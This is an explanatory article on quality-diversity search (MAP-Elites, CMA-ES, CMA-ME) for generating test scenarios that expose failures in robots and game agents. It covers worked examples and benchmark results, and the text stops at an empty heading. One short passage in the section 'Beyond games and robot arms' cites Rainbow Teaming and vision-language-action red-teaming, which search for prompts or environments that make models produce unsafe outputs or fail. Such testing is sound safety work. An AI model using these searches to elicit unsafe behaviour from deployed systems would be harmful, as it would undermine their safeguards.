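# Emitter, gradient-based and latent-space quality-diversity algorithms for finding agent failures

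## What is quality-diversity search, and what does it look for in a tested agent?

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimization algorithms that return a collection of good solutions that differ in ways the user chooses, whereas an ordinary optimizer returns a single solution. The approach comes from evolutionary robotics, where an early use was to give a robot many different gaits so that it could keep walking after damage. The same algorithms can test an agent, meaning anything that chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a driving system or a game-playing program. Each solution is then a test case, and a good test case makes the agent perform badly.

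*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) simulates a person and a robot arm sharing a table. The person sticks labels on three packages while the arm stamps them, and the two should finish as fast as possible. To stay out of the way, the robot tracks the person's hand, estimates which package the person is reaching for, and heads for a different one.

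How well this goes depends a lot on where the packages are. Six numbers give their positions, and these are the scenario parameters, written θ. The scenario is the whole test case, which includes the environment and the behaviour of everything in it except the tested agent. Here, that means the table, the packages and the simulated person. Running the scenario gives a value of the objective f, the score that the search maximizes. Bhatt and colleagues used the time the pair needs to finish, so a high f means the robot performed poorly.

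The measures m are the quantities along which scenarios should differ. One version of the test used two measures, the smallest distance between any two packages and the highest probability that the robot ever gave to a package the person was not reaching for. The archive is a rectangular grid with these measures as its axes. Each cell keeps the scenario with the highest f found there so far, called its elite. Cells near one corner hold slow runs with crowded packages and a badly mistaken robot, while cells near the opposite corner hold slow runs in which the packages were far apart and the robot's estimate was good. Coverage and the QD-score summarize the archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold an elite, and the QD-score is the sum of f over all elites, with an empty cell counting as zero.

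One of the more interesting failures turned up in the cells where the robot guessed right, which is a reason to keep them. The robot never gave a wrong package a probability above 0.3, but the run was still slow because the straight path between two work areas took the arm close to its joint limits or to a collision with itself, and it had to stop and plan again. In another scenario, from an archive with different measures, the robot set off for the package that the person was also about to choose, and noticed too late. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four such failures on a real arm, with a user copying the movements of the simulated person, so the failures can happen outside the simulator if someone acts that way. They did not attempt a user study to find out how often people would, partly because failures this rare would require a very large number of participants.

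That rarity is also why a search is needed. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a hypothetical kitchen robot that passes its user study and is then placed in a home where the stove is far from the sink. One day the user forgets to empty a pot of boiling water. The robot picks it up, stretches towards the stove, reaches its torque limit and drops it. The accident requires both an unusual kitchen and an unusual lapse, and a study with a handful of kitchens and attentive volunteers will probably include neither.

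### The formal problem

Let θ be a list of n real numbers. The objective f turns θ into one number and the measure function m turns it into k numbers. All the values that m can take form the measure space S. The quality-diversity problem is then:

for every point s in S, find the θ with m(θ) = s for which f(θ) is highest.

Nobody can solve this as it stands, because S is continuous and the answer would contain infinitely many scenarios. Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, describe the usual way out, which is to divide S into M cells and ask for one scenario in each. The relaxed problem is to maximize

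J = Σ f(θᵢ), with i running from 1 to M,

where θᵢ is the scenario in cell i. J is the QD-score. Counting empty cells as zero makes sense only if f is never negative, since otherwise filling a new cell could lower the total.

Under this relaxation, two failures with different causes can fall in the same cell, in which case the archive keeps only the more severe one. The tester therefore decides in advance what counts as a different failure, by choosing the measures and the size of the cells. Smaller cells help, but the number of cells multiplies with every added measure. With 100 divisions per axis, two measures give 10,000 cells and three give a million. Some archives instead spread a fixed number of centres through measure space and assign each scenario to the nearest one, but this makes the cells larger.

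An ordinary single-objective optimizer, given the arm test, would return the slowest layout it could find. A developer who repaired that one fault would learn little about the others. People sometimes confuse quality diversity with multi-objective optimization because both return a set of solutions, but multi-objective optimization looks for the best trade-offs between competing objectives. Suppose it maximized both completion time and wrong-package probability. It would drop a layout that takes 80 seconds with a probability of 0.3 as soon as it found one with 90 seconds and 0.8, which is worse for the robot on both counts. The joint-limit failure above is the kind of case that would be lost this way. Quality diversity doesn't treat either end of a measure as better than the other. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Togelius and colleagues,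 2019) describes it as seeking solutions across the whole measure space and not only at its extremes.

### MAP-Elites

Most later quality-diversity algorithms descend from MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). Mouret and Clune (2015) set it out in a dozen lines of pseudocode in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Applied to scenarios, it works as follows.

1. Draw some scenarios at random, evaluate each, and put it in the cell that its measures indicate. If two land in the same cell, keep the one with the higher f.
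2. Pick a filled cell at random, each with the same chance, and copy its elite θ.
3. Change the copy slightly: θ' = θ + σN(0, I). Here N(0, I) stands for a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each parameter, and σ sets how large the changes are.
4. Evaluate θ', which gives f(θ') and m(θ').
5. Find the cell for m(θ'). If it is empty, store θ' there. If its elite has a lower f, replace it. Otherwise throw θ' away. Then return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

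The algorithm has to search over the parameters θ because no one knows in advance which parameters produce which measures. A tester can choose where to place the packages, but she cannot directly specify a run in which the robot is 70% sure of the wrong one. If she could, as Mouret and Clune remark, she could go through measure space cell by cell and would not need the algorithm.

The usual explanation for how small random changes to old elites can fill distant cells is that elites serve as stepping stones. Mouret and Clune traced where elites came from in a task where small neural networks had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Most elites had a parent fairly close by in the archive, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across it, but over many generations their lineages passed through many regions. A mediocre solution in one cell can thus be the ancestor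 of an excellent one in another, and a search that kept only the best solution so far would have discarded it. In the same task, MAP-Elites also found a better single solution than an evolutionary algorithm that searched only for the best one. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary, however, and Fontaine and colleagues point to other work in which algorithms without an archive match or beat MAP-Elites at finding one best solution, so it is safer to claim only that MAP-Elites is good at filling the map.

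The noise in step 3 treats every direction as equally promising. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, suspected that it is not so, because elites from very different cells often have parameters in common. All fast walking gaits might need the same high-frequency rhythm, for instance. Their variant picks a second elite at random and also moves along the line between the two:

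θ' = θᵢ + σ₁N(0, I) + σ₂(θⱼ − θᵢ)N(0, 1).

The last factor is a single random number, so it multiplies every component of the difference between the elites by the same amount and can reverse its sign. With parameters scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Vassiliades and Mouret set σ₁ to 0.01 and σ₂ to 0.2. For two elites at distance 1, a typical step is then about 0.2 along the line between them and 0.01 in any other direction. Steps along the line shorten as the elites get closer together, while the σ₁ term maintains some exploration in all directions.

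How much this helps depends on whether the elites cluster. On a mathematical test function with 100 parameters, the new operator reached a higher best score in 10,000 evaluations than isotropic noise alone did in 100,000. It also filled the archive faster for a simulated arm with twelve joints. The gain was modest for a six-legged robot, whose elites seemed to fall into several separate clusters. After half a million evaluations, the operator had filled 7,274 of 10,000 cells, against roughly 6,700 with isotropic noise. None of the three experiments was a search for failures. Scenarios that defeat an agent may share a feature, such as two packages close together, but the agent may also fail in them for unrelated reasons. In that case, there is no particular reason to expect failures along the line between two such scenarios.

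### CMA-ES

The line operator takes a direction from pairs of elites. Other optimization methods learn directions from the search's own recent successes. The best known is CMA-ES, the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy, which optimizes a single objective and has no archive or measures. Much of the later work in quality diversity builds on it. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) presents it for minimization; here the signs are reversed so that a higher f is better.

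The algorithm maintains a Gaussian cloud in parameter space, with a centre θ*, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C that gives the cloud its shape. Each generation begins by sampling λ scenarios from it:

θₖ = θ* + σN(0, C), for k = 1 to λ.

It evaluates them all and ranks them by f. Then it moves the centre to a weighted average of the better ones, typically the top half, with the largest weight on the best.

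Next comes the shape. For each selected scenario the algorithm computes the step that led there, yᵢ = (θᵢ − θ*)/σ, using the old centre and not the new one. It then blends these steps into the covariance matrix:

C ← (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ,

where the wᵢ are the weights and c is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The matrix yᵢyᵢᵀ stretches the cloud along the line of yᵢ, so steps like the successful ones become more likely in the next generation. If the arm keeps getting slower whenever one package moves left while another moves right, the cloud lengthens along that combination of changes. Isotropic noise would go on trying all combinations equally.

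Measuring the survivors from the old centre matters a great deal. Hansen illustrates this on a plain slope, where the best 50 of 150 samples survive, all on the uphill side. Their steps from the old centre are long and point uphill, so the cloud stretches that way. If they were measured from their own average instead, their uphill spread would be small, and the cloud would shrink in the direction of progress, which could make the search stop too early. The complete algorithm also adapts σ and keeps a decaying sum of the centre's recent moves, so that moves in similar directions count for more than moves that cancel out.

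These updates use only the ranking of the sampled scenarios, not how far apart their scores are, and the ranking does not have to be by f. When it is, CMA-ES converges on one bad scenario. Ranking the samples by how much each would improve an archive makes CMA-ES fill the archive's cells instead, which is the idea behind the components called emitters.

### What a new scenario is worth

The archive improvement of a new scenario θ' is Δ = f(θ') minus the f of the elite in the cell where θ' lands. An empty cell counts as having an f of zero.

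Suppose an archive has four cells, three with elites at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 and one empty. Coverage is 75%, and the QD-score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 2.0. If a new scenario with f = 0.6 arrives in the cell that holds 0.4, it replaces the elite. Δ is 0.2, the QD-score rises to 2.2 and coverage stays at 75%. If a scenario with f = 0.3 arrives in the empty cell instead, Δ is 0.3, the QD-score rises to 2.3 and coverage reaches 100%. The milder failure raises the QD-score more because the archive had no failure of that kind. If the 0.6 scenario landed in the cell that holds 0.7, Δ would be −0.1 and the archive would not change.

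The two figures are best read together. An archive with two elites at 1.0 and two empty cells also has a QD-score of 2.0, but its coverage is 50%, and a tester looking for severe failures might prefer it. A cell can be empty because no scenario has its combination of measures, or because the search did not find one that does. Mouret and Clune measure coverage as a share of only the cells that can be filled, so 75% under the plain definition could be 100% under theirs.

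A full cell doesn't prove failure either. It holds the worst case found there, which the agent may have handled quite well. A region of such cells can still contain failures that the search missed. Bhatt and colleagues also tested an arm that a person steers by joystick while the robot guesses the target and assists. After 10,000 evaluations, the MAP-Elites archive showed no failures where the person steered almost perfectly and the two possible targets were far apart. Stronger searches with the same number of evaluations found some there.

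### Where the search runs into trouble

Nikolaidis divides the work into four steps that repeat until the budget runs out: search for new scenario parameters, generate the scenario in a simulator, evaluate it, and update the archive. The simplest version draws the parameters uniformly at random each time.

With many parameters, uniform sampling leaves most of the archive empty. Fontaine and colleagues consider a measure that is the average of n parameters, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is 1/√(12n), which is about 0.03 for n = 100. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into ten cells, only about one sample in two thousand falls outside the middle two, even though the other cells are reachable. For the six numbers of the package test, the standard deviation of such an average is 0.12, so the samples are much less crowded. MAP-Elites does better than uniform sampling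 because it starts from scenarios it has already found, so the rule for storing scenarios also affects where it searches next. Nikolaidis treats that rule as a problem in its own right.

Other samples are not valid tests. A random kitchen may have the pot on top of the stove or beyond the robot's reach. In the package test, the simulator can run only if every package lies inside its work area and clear of the others. A scenario can satisfy all such constraints and still be one that no user will meet, because the layout is bizarre or because people do not move like the simulated person. Simulator errors can also cause failures. Some of the failures that Bhatt and colleagues first found came from small mistakes in the file that describes the robot, which put certain packages where the simulated arm could not reach them but the real arm could. A search that maximizes failure cannot favor genuine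 faults over these failures.

Quality-diversity search can also take a long time. Evaluating one package scenario takes about two minutes, so 10,000 evaluations run one after another take about two weeks. Vassiliades and Mouret report that building a repertoire of robot behaviours with MAP-Elites typically takes a few million evaluations, and one million at that pace would occupy one machine for nearly four years. Where the agent or its surroundings behave randomly, each evaluation needs several rollouts (simulated runs of the same scenario), which multiplies the time again. Nikolaidis notes that better scenarios soon displace most of those found early on, so in the first stages a fast surrogate model's rough predictions of f and m may be enough to replace the simulator.

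## How did a way of generating game levels become a way of testing agents?

Most of the methods for this kind of testing come from research on video games. Since the 1980s, some games have used algorithms to generate levels, weapons and quests, a practice called procedural content generation. The levels have to be playable and different enough from one another that players don't get bored. Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* that many older methods sacrifice one of these requirements for the other, while a single quality-diversity run can produce a large set of levels that meets both.

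### Generating levels that are playable

In a "bullet hell" game, the player dodges dense patterns of projectiles until an enemy's health runs out. *Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, 2018) generated levels for such games with a variant of MAP-Elites. Each level is a script that specifies which devices fire bullets, and when, at what angle and at what speed. The search varies 11 lists of 23 whole numbers, which a grammar translates into a script. An agent then plays the level using A*, a standard method that looks ahead through possible moves and follows the most promising ones. The objective increases with how long the agent survives. The three measures are how often the agent changes its movement, how many bullets come close to it, and how much of the screen the bullets cover.

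Ordinary MAP-Elites did poorly at this. Devices can create further devices, and some scripts produced millions of them in a fraction of a second, which made the search very slow. Khalifa and colleagues therefore gave every cell two populations, a method called constrained MAP-Elites. One population contains levels that satisfy two constraints, a cap on the number of devices and at least ten bullets on screen for more than half of the time. The other contains levels that break a constraint, and a separate score favors those with bullets on screen for more of the time. A level that starts to satisfy both constraints moves to the first population, so an invalid level can still be the ancestor of a good one.

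Khalifa and colleagues could also handicap the playing agent by making it repeat each action for several frames or by giving it less time to plan. They ran nine combinations of these settings for 24 hours each. The more dexterous agents survived levels that required more changes of movement than any level in the clumsier agents' archives. Khalifa and colleagues concluded that these levels are too demanding for a clumsy agent but can still be completed, which is close to what a tester wants. The evidence is indirect because they compared archives and did not make the clumsy agents play the harder levels. An agent that must repeat its actions will also tend to change its movement less often on any level, so part of the difference may come from the measure itself.

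Some of this work used no agent to play the levels. *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that suggests dungeon rooms to a human designer. The designer picks two measures, such as the room's symmetry and its similarity to her own draft. A dungeon is feasible if paths lead from the first room to every tile where a player can stand. No agent plays the dungeon to check whether the enemies along those paths can be beaten.

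*Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls descriptions of the level itself, such as its symmetry, content-centered, and descriptions of what happens during play player-centered. *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019) uses a player-centered description, sorting short scenes from Super Mario Bros by which of eight game mechanics, such as jumping or collecting a coin, an agent triggers. According to Gravina and colleagues, this search filled about 100 of 256 cells on average. Some of the others are impossible to fill, since Mario cannot kill an enemy without at least jumping. Player-centered measures require an agent to play the level, and they reveal something about the agent's behavior as well as about the level.

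### When failure becomes the objective

Gravina and colleagues proposed using quality diversity to debug game-playing agents by generating levels that are demonstrably playable but that the agent cannot beat. This requires few changes to the method, since a generator still turns parameters into a scenario, an agent still plays it, and an archive still sorts the results. Nikolaidis describes both level generation and agent testing in his review, with a search for Mario levels that an agent can finish and another for kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked where two agents may struggle to coordinate.

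The main change is that the objective now rises as the agent does worse. The measures also serve a different purpose. A game designer varies symmetry because players like variety, while a tester wants to know how close together two objects can be before a robot confuses them, or how erratic a user can be before the robot stops being helpful. In testing, the measures describe the conditions under which the agent fails, and the archive shows roughly where failures begin.

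Unsolvable levels cause much more trouble when the objective changes from survival to failure. An agent that survives a level proves that it can be survived, and under the survival objective a level that nobody could survive gets a low score. When the objective is failure, a screen full of bullets with no gap gets the highest score and keeps levels that would expose a real weakness out of its cell. This defect in the level produces a false finding, because it looks like a fault in the agent when any other agent would have lost too. A failure counts against the agent only if some other behavior, using the same body and the same information, would have succeeded.

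A failed run looks much the same whether the scenario is unsolvable or the agent is at fault. Checking for a path, as Alvarez and colleagues do, removes some unsolvable levels but not all of them. If a stronger agent succeeds, the scenario is solvable, but if it also fails, the question stays open. The tester can also look for the cause of the failure inside the agent, remove it and run the same scenario again. If the agent now succeeds, the scenario was solvable and the tester has found the fault.

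### A robot arm with a joystick

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied the approach to robotics and followed up their failures in this way. In their simulated task, a person steers a robot arm by joystick towards one of two or three bottles on a table, and the robot guesses which one and helps. The algorithm under test, hindsight optimization, assigns each bottle a probability of being the goal and updates it from the joystick commands, assuming that people steer fairly directly towards their goal. It then moves the arm to minimize the expected remaining cost under these probabilities. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose it because it was widely used and had seemed robust to them.

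With two bottles, a scenario has nine parameters. Four set the bottles' positions within an area of 25 by 20 centimeters, all of which the arm can reach. The other five change the path of the simulated user, who follows five intermediate waypoints on a straight line to the chosen bottle. Each of these parameters shifts one waypoint sideways by up to 5 centimeters. The search therefore varies the user's behavior as well as the layout, whereas the game searches varied only the level. The objective is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, with a limit of ten seconds.

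Fontaine and Nikolaidis used three measures, two at a time. One is the distance from the user's bottle to the nearest other bottle. Another is human variation, √(d₁² + … + d₅²), where d₁ to d₅ are the five sideways shifts. This measure is zero for a user who steers straight.

The remaining measure, human rationality, treats the user as someone who chooses each velocity command u with a probability proportional to

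exp(−β × cost),

where the cost is the length of u plus the distance that would remain to the bottle afterwards. At β = 0 the commands are random, and as β grows they point ever more exactly at the bottle. The measure is the value of β that best explains the user's commands by the end of the run. It serves only to interpret the commands, which still come from the waypoints.

The study compared MAP-Elites with uniform random sampling and with CMA-ES, which maximized only completion time. Each algorithm ran for five trials per pair of measures, with 10,000 evaluations per trial. A trial took about 20 minutes on 100 parallel threads. The table lists average coverage, then average QD-score.

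| Measures | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3%; 3,464 | 24.8%; 4,540 | 62.8%; 10,128 |
| Distance and variation, two bottles | 48.4%; 7,782 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 63.0%; 11,216 |
| Distance and variation, three bottles | 41.9%; 7,586 | 34.5%; 7,265 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

MAP-Elites does best in every comparison, and its lead in coverage is largest when rationality is a measure. A single displaced waypoint can make a user look irrational, so most random samples have low rationality. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this distortion, meaning that large regions of parameter space map to a small region of measure space.

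The QD-score doesn't show one strength of CMA-ES, which is that the cells it fills have longer completion times on average. With distance and variation as measures, the archive has 2,500 cells. For two bottles, dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average completion time of about 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random sampling. The order is the same in the other two rows. These averages cover different cells, so they aren't directly comparable, but they fit the expectation that CMA-ES would concentrate on severe failures and leave much of the archive empty.

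### The failures and the repair

Some failures were unsurprising. If the user steers erratically, the robot can infer that she wants the wrong bottle and go there. But the archive also contained timeouts with a user who steered almost perfectly. In one, a bottle stood close behind the other, and the user wanted the far one. The arm reached the near bottle on its way and stopped.

In both cases the arm stayed at the wrong bottle even though the user kept steering towards the right one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed the scenarios, inspected the published code and found two causes that work together. The first is the robot's cost function, which is constant far from a bottle but falls linearly once the arm is within a set distance of it. When the arm passes close to one bottle, that bottle's cost drops well below the other's, and nearly all the probability moves to it. The second is the simulated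 user's input, which is proportional to the distance to the next waypoint. Close to a waypoint, the input is so weak that the robot's own command cancels it.

When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the linear part of the cost function, the arm reached the right bottle in both scenarios, so the scenarios were solvable and the failures came from the robot. But the linear part can help the user line up the gripper with an object. Instead of deleting it, they recommend making the distance at which it begins proportional to the distance between the bottles. Nikolaidis later wrote that the team had used the failures to refine the cost function and prevent the robot from failing. The study describes a test of only two scenarios, and a corrected robot may fail in new places, so a broader claim would need a new search to support it.

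The second cause makes the failure less severe than it seems from the timeout. The arm came free when the user pushed as hard as possible towards the right bottle, so a real user could always reach it eventually, but would have to push hard against the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced some of the scenarios with a physical arm and joystick.

The search found the arrangement with bottles standing in a line because it was the slowest one in its cell. None of the measures described alignment, and the researchers recognized the pattern only by replaying it. They suggest making alignment a measure in a later search and, more generally, revising the first set of measures once some failures are known.

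Fontaine and Nikolaidis also used archives to compare hindsight optimization with policy blending, which here moved the arm by a weighted sum of the robot's command (60%) and the user's (40%). The new task had one bottle behind an obstacle, and one measure recorded whether the arm hit the obstacle. Policy blending filled 69% of its archive and hindsight optimization 47%. The lower figure is better here, because many of hindsight optimization's empty cells could be filled only by a collision. Policy blending caused collisions even with a nearly perfect user. If the user steers around one side of the obstacle and the robot around the other, each path is safe but the weighted sum leads into the obstacle. Earlier theoretical work had predicted this. Hindsight optimization also had a few collisions, but Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced them to occasional delays in the simulator's velocity commands,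 so these were false findings too.

### Beyond games and robot arms

Nikolaidis points to work that generates diverse safety-critical scenarios for autonomous cars. For language models, *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses MAP-Elites to collect prompts that draw unsafe replies, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the category of risk and the style of attack as examples of its measures. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests robots controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It searches for object positions, lighting and camera angles that cause frequent failures, but scores a scenario zero if every rollout fails, so that the search favors scenarios in which the robot can still succeed.

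## How does CMA-ME direct the search?

MAP-Elites picks an elite from its archive and changes it at random, without using past successes to guide later changes. Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites, or CMA-ME, replaces these random changes with several CMA-ES searches. Each search adapts based on how its latest scenarios changed the archive. Fontaine and colleagues presented CMA-ME with a benchmark that makes the weakness of random changes easy to measure.

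### Why random changes leave cells empty

In the linear projection benchmark, a scenario is a list of n numerical parameters, with no agent or simulator. One measure sums the contributions of the first half of the parameters, and the other sums those of the second half. A parameter x between −5.12 and 5.12 contributes its own value. Outside that range it contributes 5.12/x, which is less than 1 in size, so the search can't reach distant cells by making a few parameters very large. The objective is highest where every parameter equals 2.048.

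Suppose a search draws every parameter uniformly between −5.12 and 5.12. Each measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is then the mean of k = n/2 uniform numbers and has a standard deviation of √(1/(12k)). This is about 0.09 with 20 parameters (k = 10) and about 0.04 with 100 (k = 50). In both cases, roughly nine samples in ten fall within two standard deviations of the middle on both axes. That central square covers 13% of the archive with 20 parameters and only 3% with 100. A sample reaches a corner only if every parameter is at its limit.

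MAP-Elites spreads outwards from its existing elites, but slowly. Adding noise of size σ to each of the k parameters in the sum changes the sum by only about σ√k, because the random changes mostly cancel out. If every change had size σ and the same sign, the sum would move by σk, which is about seven times as far when k is 50. Fontaine and colleagues tried 101 values of σ for MAP-Elites and kept 0.5, which gave the best coverage. Even with that value, a typical step moves a measure by about 1.5% of its range with 20 parameters and 0.7% with 100.

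Progress gets harder near the edge, where many parameters are close to 5.12. If a parameter exceeds this limit, it adds about 1 to the sum instead of about 5, which moves the scenario back towards the middle. Smaller steps would avoid this, but they would slow the search everywhere else.

### The scheduler and the emitters

Each emitter in CMA-ME is a CMA-ES search with its own centre, step size and covariance matrix. Fontaine and colleagues ran 15 of them side by side on the benchmark, all feeding one shared archive. A scheduler gives each turn to the emitter that has produced the fewest scenarios so far. One turn works like this:

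1. The emitter draws a scenario from its Gaussian cloud.
2. The simulator evaluates the scenario, which gives f and m.
3. The archive stores or rejects it by the MAP-Elites rule.
4. The scheduler passes the result back to the emitter. Once the emitter has λ results (37 in the benchmark), it ranks them and either updates its cloud with the CMA-ES formulas or restarts somewhere else.

The *pyribs* software library (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) builds this loop from a separate archive, scheduler and set of emitters. Fontaine and colleagues proposed three types of emitter, which differ in how they rank scenarios and when they restart.

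An optimizing emitter ranks solutions by f, as CMA-ES does. When CMA-ES converges, the emitter restarts from a randomly chosen elite, whereas ordinary CMA-ES would restart from the best solution so far.

A random direction emitter draws a random direction in measure space and ranks the scenarios by how far they lie along it, without using f. It computes this by projecting each scenario's measures onto a line that runs in the chosen direction through the current generation's average measures. When no scenario in a generation improves the archive, the emitter restarts from a random elite with a new direction.

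An improvement emitter ranks scenarios by how they changed the archive and discards those that did not enter it. Scenarios that filled an empty cell come first, sorted by f, followed by those that replaced an elite, sorted by the archive improvement Δ. If no scenario in a generation entered the archive, the emitter restarts from a random elite. CMA-ME updates the archive after each scenario, so if two scenarios from one generation land in the same empty cell, only the first counts as filling it.

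On the benchmark, the scenarios that land furthest out tend to be those whose parameters happened to move in the same direction. The emitter's centre therefore shifts in that direction, and if several shifts in a row point the same way, the step size grows. Near the edge, long steps stop producing improvements and the spread of sampled scenarios shrinks. Once the cells around an emitter hold good elites, new scenarios there have a small Δ or none, so scenarios further away tend to rank higher.

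### One generation, ranked four ways

This example uses the joystick test with two bottles, where f is the completion time and the distance between the bottles is a measure. An emitter might produce the following five scenarios, whose numbers are invented.

| Scenario | f (seconds) | f of the elite in its cell | Δ | Distance between bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | empty | 3.0 | 12 cm |
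| B | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 15 cm |
| C | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7 cm |
| D | 5.0 | empty | 5.0 | 10 cm |
| E | 9.5 | 9.8 | −0.3 | 14 cm |

An optimizing emitter ranks them E, B, C, D, A. It ranks the slowest run first even though the archive already has a slower one of that kind. A random direction emitter pointed towards larger distances ranks them B, E, A, D, C. An improvement emitter discards E and ranks the others D, A, C, B.

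Scenario C comes third in that last ranking, although it adds the most to the QD-score. Later descriptions of CMA-ME disagree on whether it should rank third. *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (Cully, 2020) and Tjanaka and colleagues describe a ranking by archive improvement alone, which gives C, D, A, B, E. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) and *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2023) keep the priority for new cells.

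The two rules often agree, because Δ is the whole of f for a new cell but usually only a small difference for a replacement. They disagree when a mild failure, such as A, fills a new cell, or when a severe one, such as C, replaces a weak elite. The original rule spreads the search over more kinds of scenario, while ranking by Δ alone uses more of the budget where failures are getting worse. The rules become identical if an empty cell counts as a huge negative number instead of zero, because any discovery then has a larger Δ than any replacement.

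Implementations also differ in how they update the cloud and when they restart, so two results for "CMA-ME" may come from slightly different algorithms. The original improvement emitter updates its cloud from every scenario that entered the archive, which would be four of the five here, while later versions use a fixed number from the top of the ranking. Some implementations restart as soon as a generation brings no improvement, and others wait for CMA-ES to converge.

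### Results on the benchmark

Fontaine and colleagues ran the benchmark with two objectives. One, the sphere, has a single peak, and f falls with the squared distance from it. The table lists coverage, then QD-score, for the sphere.

| Method | 20 parameters | 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 14.4%; 120,210 | 7.0%; 58,128 |
| MAP-Elites | 40.4%; 337,125 | 15.6%; 133,547 |
| CMA-ME, optimizing | 10.0%; 94,009 | 3.2%; 30,933 |
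| CMA-ME, random direction | 61.5%; 438,574 | 28.3%; 234,482 |
| CMA-ME, improvement | 59.5%; 501,514 | 20.9%; 190,230 |

The optimizing emitters do worst, even though they use CMA-ES just as the other two types do. They all climb the same peak, so they keep landing in the same few cells. CMA-ES alone covers slightly more cells than they do and finds a slightly better best solution. Adding CMA-ES to an archive is therefore not enough to improve on MAP-Elites, because the gain depends on what the emitters rank solutions by.

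With 20 parameters, random direction emitters fill the most cells, but their elites score about 15% lower on average than those of the improvement emitters, so the improvement emitters have the higher QD-score. With 100 parameters, the random direction emitters have the higher QD-score because their lead in coverage outweighs their elites' lower scores. On the other objective, the Rastrigin function, which has many small peaks, both types of emitter again cover far more cells than MAP-Elites. With 20 parameters, they cover 60.5% and 64.5%, against 40.4% for MAP-Elites.

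This advantage over MAP-Elites doesn't hold in every setting. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran the sphere in 2023 on an archive with 100 divisions per axis, CMA-ME covered 43% of it, MAP-Elites 51%, and MAP-Elites with the line operator 60%. They note that CMA-ME had outperformed MAP-Elites with 500 divisions per axis, and suggest that a coarse archive changes too quickly for the emitters to keep up. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cully also used 100 divisions per axis, and there the improvement emitters needed fewer than 500 generations to reach the QD-score that MAP-Elites had after 20,000. Cully let the parameters run from −51.2 to 51.2, ten times the range in which they count in full, which may have put MAP-Elites at a disadvantage.

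Adaptive steps don't eliminate the crowding either. Tjanaka and colleagues tested CMA-MAE, a successor of CMA-ME that gives each cell an acceptance threshold, on the benchmark with ten measures. The search evaluated 540 scenarios per iteration, but after a while each iteration's scenarios fell into only about 30 cells.

### Hearthstone

Fontaine and colleagues also tried CMA-ME on Hearthstone, a card game in which two players try to reduce each other's health to zero. The search looked for ways to play one difficult deck well rather than for failures, so θ here describes the playing agent and the opponents stay the same. A neural network with 104 parameters scores the state of the game from 15 features, and the agent uses these scores to guide its search through the possible actions of its turn.

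The objective is the average difference in health between the players at the end of a game. The measures are the average number of cards in the agent's hand and the average number of turns in a game, which together separate fast, aggressive play from slow, controlling play. The archive has 10,000 cells. One evaluation consists of 200 games. Each trial had 50,000 evaluations, or ten million games, and took 12 hours on 500 processors. Fontaine and colleagues ran five trials per algorithm and used only improvement emitters for CMA-ME.

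| Method | Best win rate | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 43.4% | 16.5% | 15,275 |
| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.2% | 30,122 |
| CMA-ME | 64.1% | 28.9% | 63,396 |

CMA-ME more than doubled the QD-score of MAP-Elites, but this ratio depends on how far the scores were shifted upward. They must have been shifted, because the best CMA-ES agent had an average health difference of −3.0, and a sum of such values would be negative. Coverage and win rate don't depend on the shift. CMA-ME filled about a third more cells than MAP-Elites, and its best agent's win rate was 15 percentage points higher.

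Although CMA-ES only maximizes f, its best agent was weaker than the best agent from each of the other algorithms compared. Fontaine and colleagues suspect that the first strategies to win any games are probably aggressive, and that a search that follows them never finds strategies that control the board. An archive keeps these slower strategies, so the search can build on them later.

Crowding also appeared in the Hearthstone experiment. The number of turns was hard to vary, although nobody designed that measure to be difficult and it is probably not a linear function of the network's parameters. Testers may well see the same crowding, since many measures of an agent's behavior depend on many parameters at once. The experiment shows only that CMA-ME finds good and varied players. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* calls CMA-ME one of the most effective versions of MAP-Elites, but its own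 adversarial search uses plain MAP-Elites.

### Mixing emitters

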